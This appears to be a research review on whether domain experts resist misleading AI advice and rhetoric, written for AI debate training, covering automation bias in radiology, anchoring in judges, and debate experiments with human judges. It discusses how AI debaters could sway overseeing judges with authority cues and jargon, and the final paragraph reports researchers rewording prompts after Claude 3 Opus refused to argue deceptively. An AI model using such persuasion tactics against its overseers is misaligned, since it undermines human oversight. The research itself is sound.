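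Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors caused automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of inaccurate information. They argue that physicians given wrong information will do worse than those given correct information, whatever its source and however carefully they weigh it.

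The trial had no group that worked without advice. If the physicians given flawed advice matched the other group's 84.9% on the three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones to average 73.3% overall. If physicians would also score 62% on those cases unaided, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap comes from the help the other group received. If they would score 80% unaided, the wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, even though *Trust or Verify?*, its registration, describes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias".

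A better design would have five groups. One would receive no advice, and the others would receive right or wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a colleague, with the same wording under both labels. Comparing wrong advice with no advice would show how much harm the wrong information does, and comparing the labels would show how much of that harm depends on the advice being automated. Because automation bias involves a failure to check, the researchers should also record which evidence the physicians looked at before deciding.

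In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such X-rays but have less training in doing so. Six cases came with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but half of the participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and the other half as coming from an experienced radiologist.

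The label had no significant effect on either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, yet they followed it about as much as the supposed human advice. Experts may therefore rely on a source even when they say they distrust it. Under both labels, participants were much less accurate with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, which fits the objection to Qazi and colleagues' interpretation. But *Do as AI say* also lacked a group without advice, so it can't show how much of this difference arose because wrong advice misled participants and how much because they lacked the help of correct advice. The label did matter in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same materials but only correct advice. Participants were more accurate when they believed that the advice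 came from an AI system.

For debate training, the objection affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. Hiding the source should help if physicians trust machines too much, but not much if they are just responding to plausible false information. In that case, they need either the knowledge to reject it or an opponent who points out the mistake. A general trust in AI favours neither side in a debate, since both are AI systems, but in a consultancy it favours whatever the single adviser recommends.

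### Does experience shrink the effect or remove it?

The radiologists in *Do as AI say* made better diagnoses than the other physicians. They were more likely to reject both pieces of inaccurate advice (28% against 17%) and less likely to get both of those cases wrong (28% against 42%). But their accuracy depended at least as much on the quality of the advice as the others' did. When the advice was labelled as coming from AI, accurate advice raised the log-odds of a correct diagnosis, relative to inaccurate advice, by 2.39 for radiologists and 1.91 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The radiologists resemble the expert in the toy model, who is right more often than the novice without giving less weight to the cue.

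*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

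| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall in percentage points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 2.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 2.6 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 1.7 |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right and a large difference when it was wrong, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed most of its effect. The Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. Even so, they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

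The toy model helps to separate the pull of the suggestion from the pull of the image, either of which experience might have changed. If a right suggestion pulls a reader toward the correct category as strongly as a wrong one pulls away from it, the suggestion's pull is half the fall in log-odds between right and wrong suggestions, and the image's pull is the midpoint. On that assumption, the suggestion's pull was about 1.4 for inexperienced readers and 0.9 for very experienced ones, while the image's pull rose from about zero to 0.7. Experience would then have helped in both ways, but the suggestion would still have outweighed the image. These figures are rough because Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings to test the assumption against. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the system was simulated and that its results can't be applied directly to practice.

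In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the system had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The three inexperienced readers were certain that these spots contained no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the system, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced readers.

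This is the only result here in which experience seems to remove the effect, and it depends on three people. They also worked with a real system whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than the ones Dratsch and colleagues planted. Fear of legal consequences may be another reason to defer. Two radiologists said in their feedback that it would make them feel compelled to follow up anything the system flagged, even if they doubted it. A debate judge with no patient to answer for may feel less of this pressure, although one whose employer audits disagreements with the AI might feel something similar.

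Experts may find an adviser's omissions harder to resist than its false alarms. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In cancer cases that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they examined those images slightly less intensively than before. When the tool wrongly flagged healthy tissue, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. A false alarm marks a spot that a specialist can check and dismiss, while a missed cancer gives the specialist nothing to check, though in a debate the opponent could point out the omission.

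A trial in real clinics provides some contrary evidence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, so the specialists evidently didn't copy its assessments wholesale. But nobody planted errors in those assessments, so the trial provides little evidence of how the specialists would have responded to a wrong one.

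More experience probably reduces the harm from wrong advice, mainly because experienced readers see more in the evidence. They may also give the advice less weight, but this is less clear. The mammography and aneurysm-scan studies suggest that they do, while the studies of chest X-rays and finance reviewers show no such reduction. Training in the use of AI isn't enough to prevent the harm, since all of Qazi and colleagues' physicians had been trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with similar physicians, tests nudges as a further remedy.

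### When deferring is reasonable

An expert can reason well and still follow wrong advice. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The expert is 80% sure of one, and an adviser who is right 90% of the time recommends the other. If their mistakes are independent, the advice gives odds of 9 to 1 for the adviser's answer, and the expert's own judgment gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Together these make the odds 9 to 4 in favour of the adviser's answer, or 69%. The expert should switch, even though the advice will sometimes be wrong. If an experiment counts only the cases where it is wrong, this sensible policy will look like a bias.

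The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had seen the supposed system get ten mammograms right in a row. In the second set, copying every suggestion would have produced 28 correct answers out of 40, or 70%. If the accuracy rates in the table hold for that set, the very experienced readers got about 71% right and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced readers would therefore have done better by copying every suggestion, while the very experienced readers, with fifteen years of practice, did about one percentage point better than copying.

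Resisting good advice also makes experts less accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians were tested on diagnostic reasoning. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so the physicians with access would have done better by relying on it more. People often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to do so. Selecting judges who resist AI advice would therefore be a mistake if they resisted good and bad advice alike.

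Peer reviewers have a similar defence. Ahujaa (2022), in *The system of peer review tends to favour established names and institutions*, notes that one might call status a reasonable shortcut, since prizes are one benchmark of quality. Tomkins and colleagues treat it as an open question of ethics and policy whether reviewers should use an institution's reputation as evidence that a paper is interesting. The defence is strongest for someone deciding which of a hundred papers to read. It is weaker for a reviewer who has read the paper, because the author's name is only a clue to qualities the reviewer can now examine directly. In *Nobel and novice*, the name could not distinguish a better paper from a worse one, because Smith and Inoua were co-authors of the same paper.

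The defence has a more basic problem in debate training, where the debater chooses the cue. A cue is evidence for an answer only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose human advisers mention a respected authority in 80% of the cases where they are right and 40% of the cases where they are wrong. A judge who hears such a mention should double the odds that the adviser is right. Now suppose training rewards debaters for mentioning authorities until both sides do it every time. A mention should then leave the odds unchanged, but a judge who learned from human advisers will keep doubling them. If the debater with the weaker case relies on authority more, because it has less evidence to offer, a mention should count against the debater who makes it.

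A debater can gain from any appeal to authority that its opponent fails to match or rebut. Such an appeal takes almost no effort, because the debater can write that leading specialists agree without having the long record of being right that a Nobel laureate or a reliable diagnostic system has.

Even a system's real track record gives a judge no reason to prefer one side of a debate when the same model plays both debaters, as in the debate training by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. The model might be right on 95% of ordinary questions, but both sides share that record.

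A judge can still reasonably defer to an authority that the debater doesn't control. If a debater cites a clinical guideline, the judge can check that it exists and recommends what the debater claims. A specialist is more likely to know which guideline applies and whether a newer one has replaced it. But specialists also recognise more of the names that might impress them. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, putting Smith's name on the invitation did more to attract highly cited researchers than less cited ones, probably because the highly cited ones were more likely to know who he was. A debater that cites real authorities selectively could learn which ones a specialist judge respects.

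## Does the protection end at the edge of the expert's field?

The protection probably ends at the edge of the expert's field, but the evidence is indirect. The jargon studies suggest that readers resist technical language from sciences they know, but psychologists and biomedical researchers showed no special wariness of bold claims from their own field. The best evidence that expertise protects judgment only within a field comes from law, and it concerns political loyalty rather than rhetoric. Other experiments found that irrelevant details sway experts even on questions in their own field, especially where they rarely learn whether they were right.

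### The same judges on law and on climate change

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied identity-protective cognition, in which people read evidence in ways that favour their own groups. They gave two legal problems and a list of risks to society to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They also measured everyone's values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian.

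In one problem, a law forbade leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were leaving water for migrants crossing illegally, and the other half read that they were building a fence to keep migrants out. The defendants' purpose has no bearing on whether a water container is junk, but it strongly affected the public's judgments. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found a violation when the defendants were helping migrants and 41% when they were building the fence. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The other problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre that either supported or opposed abortion.

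The table shows how far the irrelevant detail moved each group toward the verdict that suited their values, averaged over both problems.

| Group | Average shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' result was about 20 times more probable if the detail had no effect on them than if it moved them by 10 points, but only about three times more probable than if it moved them by 5 points. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small bias.

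Participants also rated how serious various risks were, including global warming, nuclear power and the legalisation of marijuana. Judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training gives people "domain-specific immunity", which protects them only when they reason about law. Because lawyers did about as well as judges, the researchers credit legal training and experience in general, not the habit of being neutral on the bench.

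They attribute this to pattern recognition. A strong chess player sees at once which features of a position matter, having seen similar positions over thousands of hours of play. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought that lawyers have a comparable "situation sense" for cases. On this account, a lawyer reading about the water containers notices the wording of the statute, while a layperson notices the migrants. But a lawyer reading about nuclear power has no similar experience to draw on and relies on the same loyalties as everyone else.

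General reasoning ability does not seem to protect experts outside their field. An earlier sample of state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer, against about 0.65 for the public. But Kahan and colleagues cite several studies in which the people most inclined to careful reasoning were the most polarised on issues such as climate change, which may be because they use their extra ability to defend their side.

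However, the results for law and risk are not directly comparable. In the legal problems, the researchers changed a detail at random and measured how verdicts responded. For the risks, they only compared people's opinions with their values. A judge's opinion on global warming may be decades old, and how serious a risk seems depends partly on what someone cares about. A better test would give judges unfamiliar evidence about a risk, such as a pesticide, and vary an irrelevant detail, as in the legal problems.

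Percentages also make the lawyers look steadier than they were in the problem about the leak. Between 82% and 95% of the relevant lawyers found a violation, which puts them on the flat part of the toy model's curve. The centre's politics shifted the lawyers' responses by about 4 percentage points on average and the public's by about 11. In log-odds, those shifts are about 0.51 for the lawyers and 0.45 for the public, so this problem gives little evidence that lawyers were less sensitive. The problem about the water containers gives better evidence, because only 25% to 40% of the lawyers found a violation, well away from either extreme. Their shifts cancelled out, while the public's averaged about 1.3 in log-odds.

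### A sympathetic defendant

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers also varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect.

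They later repeated the experiment with 91 students. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares both groups with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given nearly the same task. It estimates that an unsympathetic defendant raised the judges' chance of upholding the conviction by 35 percentage points and the students' by about one. When the defendant was sympathetic but precedent favoured upholding the conviction, about 40% of the judges upheld it, compared with 91% of the students and all of GPT-4o's runs.

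The judges, who had more legal expertise than the students, responded more to the irrelevant detail. They may have felt freer to reach the result that seemed fair, since the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. Posner and Saran also note that remorse might bear on the defendant's intent, in which case it was not quite irrelevant. The sample is tiny, and the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversing it, which looks like noise. A war-crimes appeal is also far from an American federal judge's usual work, so the case may be near the edge of their field. But Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar case to 299 judges in seven countries, and precedent again had barely any detectable effect.

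These results can be consistent with the findings of Kahan and colleagues, who measured whether judges with opposing values moved apart. If a remorseful defendant appeals to conservative and liberal judges alike, they all move in the same direction, and a measure of polarisation doesn't detect the shift. Debate training makes this shared shift more worrying than polarisation, because a debater facing many judges gains most from a cue that works on all of them.

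None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They wrote about precedent, the statute and policy, so asking judges to explain their verdicts might not reveal what swayed them.

### Numbers that carry no information

Judges have also shown anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift toward a number the person has just considered. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first had to rule on a frivolous motion claiming the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected the motion. They then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who never saw it.

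*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports several similar results. In one, administrative law judges awarded a median of $6,250 for mental anguish in a discrimination case. When the plaintiff mentioned a television show in which someone had won $415,300, the median rose to $50,000. In *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (2026), Rachlinski and Wistrich report that in experiments with 563 judges, even a street address affected the numbers they chose.

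Whether expertise weakens anchoring is unclear. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research in which experience reduced the effect without removing it. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a sentence, and the total influenced the sentence regardless of their expertise or experience. Most of the experiments with judges show that legal expertise does not remove the effect, but they had no lay comparison group, so they cannot show whether laypeople would have done worse.

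Anchoring may also be less of a threat to a debate judge who only picks a winner than to one who scores answers from 0 to 100. According to one theory, an anchor distorts how people turn an impression into a number but doesn't change the impression itself. People who have just estimated a raccoon's weight give a lower weight for a giraffe, but they don't think the giraffe is any shorter. An opponent can respond to an anchor by suggesting a different number, but that may not help much. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes an analysis of legal cases in which these counter-anchors worked to some extent but could not substantially reduce the first anchor's effect.

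### Philosophers and the order of examples

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers on puzzles that many of them teach. In the best-known puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they consider the push first, although the order changes nothing about either case.

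In a 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported order effects of similar size among professional philosophers, other academics and the public. The order of the examples also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015 they made philosophers wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion were no less affected.

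A debater controls the order of its own examples, so it could use that order to sway a judge. The finding is also more informative than most of the anchoring studies because of its comparison groups. Philosophers judged questions central to their field, and their expertise gave them no measurable advantage over other people.

### A lecture outside everyone's field

The Dr. Fox lecture, first given in 1970, tested how professionals would rate a talk on a subject they knew nothing about. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They chose the topic so that the audience could not judge it. They coached him to fill the talk with invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and jokes. Across three audiences, 55 psychiatrists,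 psychologists, educators and other professionals gave him overwhelmingly favourable evaluations.

The study suggests that advanced training in one subject did not stop people from approving of nonsense in another. People often cite it as proof that experts are gullible, though nobody in the audience was there as an expert on game theory. Even the narrower finding rests on weak evidence, because the researchers had no control group and could not compare the lecture with a dull delivery of the same nonsense or a lively delivery of a sound talk. They also used yes-or-no questions and did not test what anyone had learned. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study in 2014 with better questions, audiences still enjoyed the lecture but said they had learned little from it. The original audiences may have been praising a performance, whereas a debate judge has to decide whether a claim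 is true.

### Why experts may not notice the boundary

Experts can decline to judge what they don't know only if they recognise where their knowledge ends, and experiments published in 2015 by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning suggest that many do not. The researchers asked people how well they knew various financial terms, including some they had made up, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed to know more of the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fake did not weaken this link. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to recognise more places that did not exist.

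The participants were not credentialed experts, and claiming to recognise a term is a smaller mistake than accepting an argument built on it. But participants overclaimed specifically in the subjects they thought they knew. A debater who invents a plausible biological term might therefore be more likely to persuade a judge who feels knowledgeable about biology than one who has to ask what the term means.

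The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne points out that many questions need evidence and methods from several fields, so an expert can trespass while working on what looks like a familiar problem. Pauling knew a great deal about the chemistry of vitamin C, but clinical trials are needed to find out whether it cures people.

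### Which fields should produce protected judges?

In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman had long documented errors in expert judgment and Klein had long studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were good. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, since people also become confident in fields where neither does.

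Kahneman and Klein cite a survey by James Shanteau, who listed chess masters, physicists, mathematicians and accountants among the experts who tend to perform well. His list of poor performers included stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges. The same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another. A therapist, for example, sees immediately how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out how the patient is doing five years later.

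These conditions concern accuracy (*s* in the toy model), but they probably matter for *b* as well. Quick feedback on mistakes gives people a chance to learn that confident wording predicts nothing, and without any feedback they can go on trusting it for a whole career.

The evidence mostly fits the conditions. There is no correct sum for mental anguish, and philosophers never see an outcome that proves a verdict on the trolley problem wrong. Radiologists can also lack timely feedback, because a missed cancer may take years to come to light and may never be traced back to the original image. Statutory interpretation fits less well. No experiment can establish what a statute means, yet Kahan's lawyers and judges largely agreed. Lawyers do learn from exams, opposing counsel and appeals which readings other lawyers will accept, and that may be enough to keep their attention on the text. This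 would make them consistent with one another but not necessarily correct, since a profession can share a mistake. Kahan and colleagues measured only consistency, because both problems were ambiguous.

This favours debate judges from fields where outcomes or proofs expose experts' mistakes. Mathematicians and programmers have a further advantage because they can often check an argument line by line or run the code instead of relying on intuition. Credentials alone seem unlikely to give judges much protection in long-range political forecasting and much of ethics.

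### A drug trial with two kinds of expert

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether a trial shows that a heart drug helps patients. Alice says it does, and Bob correctly says it doesn't. In this hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients got the drug and 1,000 got a placebo.

| Patients | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 26 of 200 (13.0%) | 12 of 200 (6.0%) |
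| Without diabetes | 74 of 800 (9.3%) | 86 of 800 (10.8%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) |

Alice argues that the drug halved deaths among diabetics and describes in fluent medical language how it protects their blood vessels. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would appear by chance in a given subgroup only about 1.7% of the time. Bob replies that the researchers looked at 20 subgroups. If these were independent, the probability that at least one would show such a difference by chance is 1 − 0.983^20, or about 29%. He adds that patients without diabetes did slightly worse on the drug, which Alice's account doesn't explain.

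A statistician will see at once how strong this point is. A cardiologist may see it too, but will also find Alice's account of the blood vessels familiar and easy to follow. Medical training does not guarantee skill with probabilities. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease, when one person in 1,000 had it and 5% of healthy people tested positive. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

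Alice also points out that hospital admissions fell from 190 to 150, and that the researchers had named admissions in advance as their main outcome, so Bob can't complain about 20 subgroups. Bob replies that the drug noticeably slows the pulse, so the doctors could guess who was taking it, and the same doctors decided whom to admit. The cardiologist knows how obvious the slower pulse would be and how much discretion doctors have over admissions, while the statistician has to rely on someone else's word for both.

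Choosing the judge by the question's topic would give this debate to the cardiologist. Alice would then do best to talk about diabetics, or about admissions if the statistician were judging instead. Either argument would be enough to show a benefit, so Bob has to win on both. In the toy model at *r* = 1, an expert is right 83% of the time and a novice 50%. If each specialist is a novice in the other's field and the two rulings are independent, a single specialist upholds both of Bob's objections about 42% of the time, which is worse than deciding the whole debate by coin toss. If the statistician rules on the subgroups and the cardiologist on the admissions, the figure rises to 69%.

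A biostatistician who has worked on heart drugs would be the best single judge. Without one, it makes more sense to split the debate into the points that decide it and send each to someone who can check it. Someone has to notice, though, that the dispute has crossed into another field. Bob has a reason to point this out when the judge is about to miss his objection, but Alice can say the same of any judge who is about to rule against her.

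## What do AI debate experiments show about the judge's knowledge?

AI debate experiments show that hearing a debate can make people more accurate, but they show very little about whether judges who know the subject are harder to sway. Among the main experiments with human judges, only one varied the rhetoric and asked judges about their expertise. It found no sign that expertise protected them, but none of its measures captured domain expertise. Most of the others deliberately recruited judges who lacked the relevant knowledge.

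### Detective stories with one side rewritten

Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to each judge a debate about one of four detective puzzles. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. The judges never saw the story and read only six short speeches, in which each side described the facts, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. Judges earned a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict.

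Each puzzle had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which either the right or the wrong side used one of four manipulations. There were 68 debates in total.

| Manipulation | Shift toward the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring on an early framing of the case | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
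| Logical fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant, but the effect of each manipulation on its own is not, since only about 75 people judged debates containing each one. The effect of jargon could be anything from a slight backfire to a shift of 18 points.

The pooled figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because people saw only rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge. Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues showed every altered debate to six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This selection makes the study less representative of everyday arguments, but perhaps more representative of debate training, which also favors arguments that persuade the judge.

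The opponent also had no chance to respond to the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent answered only the original speeches, and nobody told the judge that a long speech was mostly padding or that an argument rested on a fallacy. An opponent who could respond to the rewritten speeches might reduce the effect.

The first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, 67% when the first speaker had the rewritten speeches, and 50% when the second speaker had them. Compared with the plain debates, the rewriting seems to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference may be noise.

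Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they never changed the order within a puzzle, so the two puzzles where that debater spoke first may just have been easier than the other two. Overall, the judges were right about 52% of the time, so the debates barely helped them find the culprit.

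### Experience with mysteries, debates and rhetoric

Participants rated their experience judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with mysteries and with the manipulation they had seen. None of these ratings predicted higher accuracy. People who were very familiar with mysteries did worse than those who were not, with 42% correct against 58%. Familiarity with the manipulation made no difference to how often people sided with the debater who used it.

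The result for mystery fans (p = 0.048) may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues compared four measures of expertise with two outcomes, and eight independent tests with no real effects would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one result that strong. The choice of innocent suspects could also explain the result. They picked the ones who had fooled readers of a mystery website, and people who read a lot of mysteries may have shared those readers' suspicions. An expert judge could have a similar problem if debaters learned which mistakes are common in the expert's field.

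High confidence did not indicate accuracy either. The 107 participants who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Among people who judged altered debates, each additional point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of choosing the manipulated side. Carro and colleagues found the opposite relationship in debates about science and technology, where judges were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Whether an expert's confidence indicates accuracy may therefore depend on the kind of debate.

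One result suggests that noticing rhetoric helps people resist it. Of the 297 people who judged altered debates, 88 correctly identified the more biased side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it. People were also poor at detecting the manipulation. About 49% reported bias in the unaltered debates, compared with 55% in the altered ones.

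Judges who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate as those who didn't (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the manipulated side was right about half the time. A judge who discounts padded speeches will avoid some wrong verdicts but also reject some correct accusations.

Knowing which evidence to look at may help more. Among participants who explained their verdicts, the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. In the necklace puzzle, the important clue was heel marks in the carpet, but some judges were distracted by a colonel's baggy suit, which had pockets big enough to hide a necklace. Relying on physical evidence still didn't protect people from rhetoric. In altered debates, they chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, slightly more than the average for people who gave explanations. In the toy model's terms, they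 had a higher *s* without a lower *b*. However, almost all of their explanations came from two puzzles.

This is weak evidence about domain expertise, because participants rated themselves and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory. The cases were also fictional, so nobody had prior knowledge of them, although fans of mysteries know how such stories tend to go. A forensic scientist might have recognised misused forensic jargon, but the study did not test for that kind of knowledge.

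The sample was also too small to detect much, with only 86 people in the group that was very familiar with mysteries. Even if rhetoric had no effect on them and its average effect on everyone else, a rough calculation gives the study at most a 40% chance of finding a significant difference between the groups. So although the study found no evidence that familiarity protects judges, it would be too strong to treat that result as a sign that familiarity doesn't help.

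### Judges recruited for what they don't know

Most debate researchers try to use judges who don't know the answer, because if a chemist gives the right verdict in a debate about chemistry, it is hard to tell whether the debate helped. As a result, their experiments have no experts to compare with other judges.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fictional, the judges' knowledge of the world helped little, and in 91% of the debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consulting a single human adviser.

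The judges differed in skill even though they were equally ignorant of the stories. The best two judged 36 debates between them and were right every time, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, since a ranking always puts the lucky judges at the top. But the differences still suggest that a judge can be good at evaluating arguments without knowing the subject. Most of the participants were competitive debaters, so they had more practice at evaluating arguments than most people.

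The researchers also looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes in about 24 debates, and could assign more than one cause to each. They blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of the mistakes, or about two debates, and a judge's reliance on superficial behaviour for 13%. More often, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). Rhetoric may therefore be a minor source of error when both debaters are skilled people and the judge can question them. But the researchers could have missed some of its influence, just as the federal judges' written reasons in the war-crimes experiment left out sympathy.

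Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with AI debaters. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. For comparison, the researchers cite 89% accuracy in an earlier study where people could read the whole story, though they answered the questions directly and didn't judge debates. The comparison suggests that debate can largely make up for not having read a short text, but it can't show how someone who had read the text would respond to a persuasive liar.

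Carro and colleagues used questions about real developments on which experts exist, such as quantum computers and nuclear fusion. After exclusions, their five experiments included 507 non-experts, but the main result comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it had covered. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate clearly helped, but judges who started with more knowledge might have gained less.

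*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post about Elasky and colleagues' work on code and logic problems, compares five pairs of AI models. In three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made almost no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. If people are similar, an expert would start with higher accuracy but learn less from each debate, unless the debaters knew much more than the expert.

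### People who can't program, judging code

Hiding a story from a judge creates only a small knowledge gap, because the judge could close it by reading for half an hour. A research group at New York University tried to create a larger gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. They could also use a search engine.

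The group ran two pilots, each with five judges who completed ten debates and ten consultancies between them. The debaters were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both among the best models of early 2024. On easy problems, the models defending the wrong answer argued too poorly to mislead anyone reliably. On harder ones, the models defending the right answer also made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused to cooperate with any prompt that hinted at lying, so the researchers removed the explicit instructions to mislead the judge. They also gave the model defending the wrong answer a false record of the program's steps so that it could argue more concretely, but this helped only a little.

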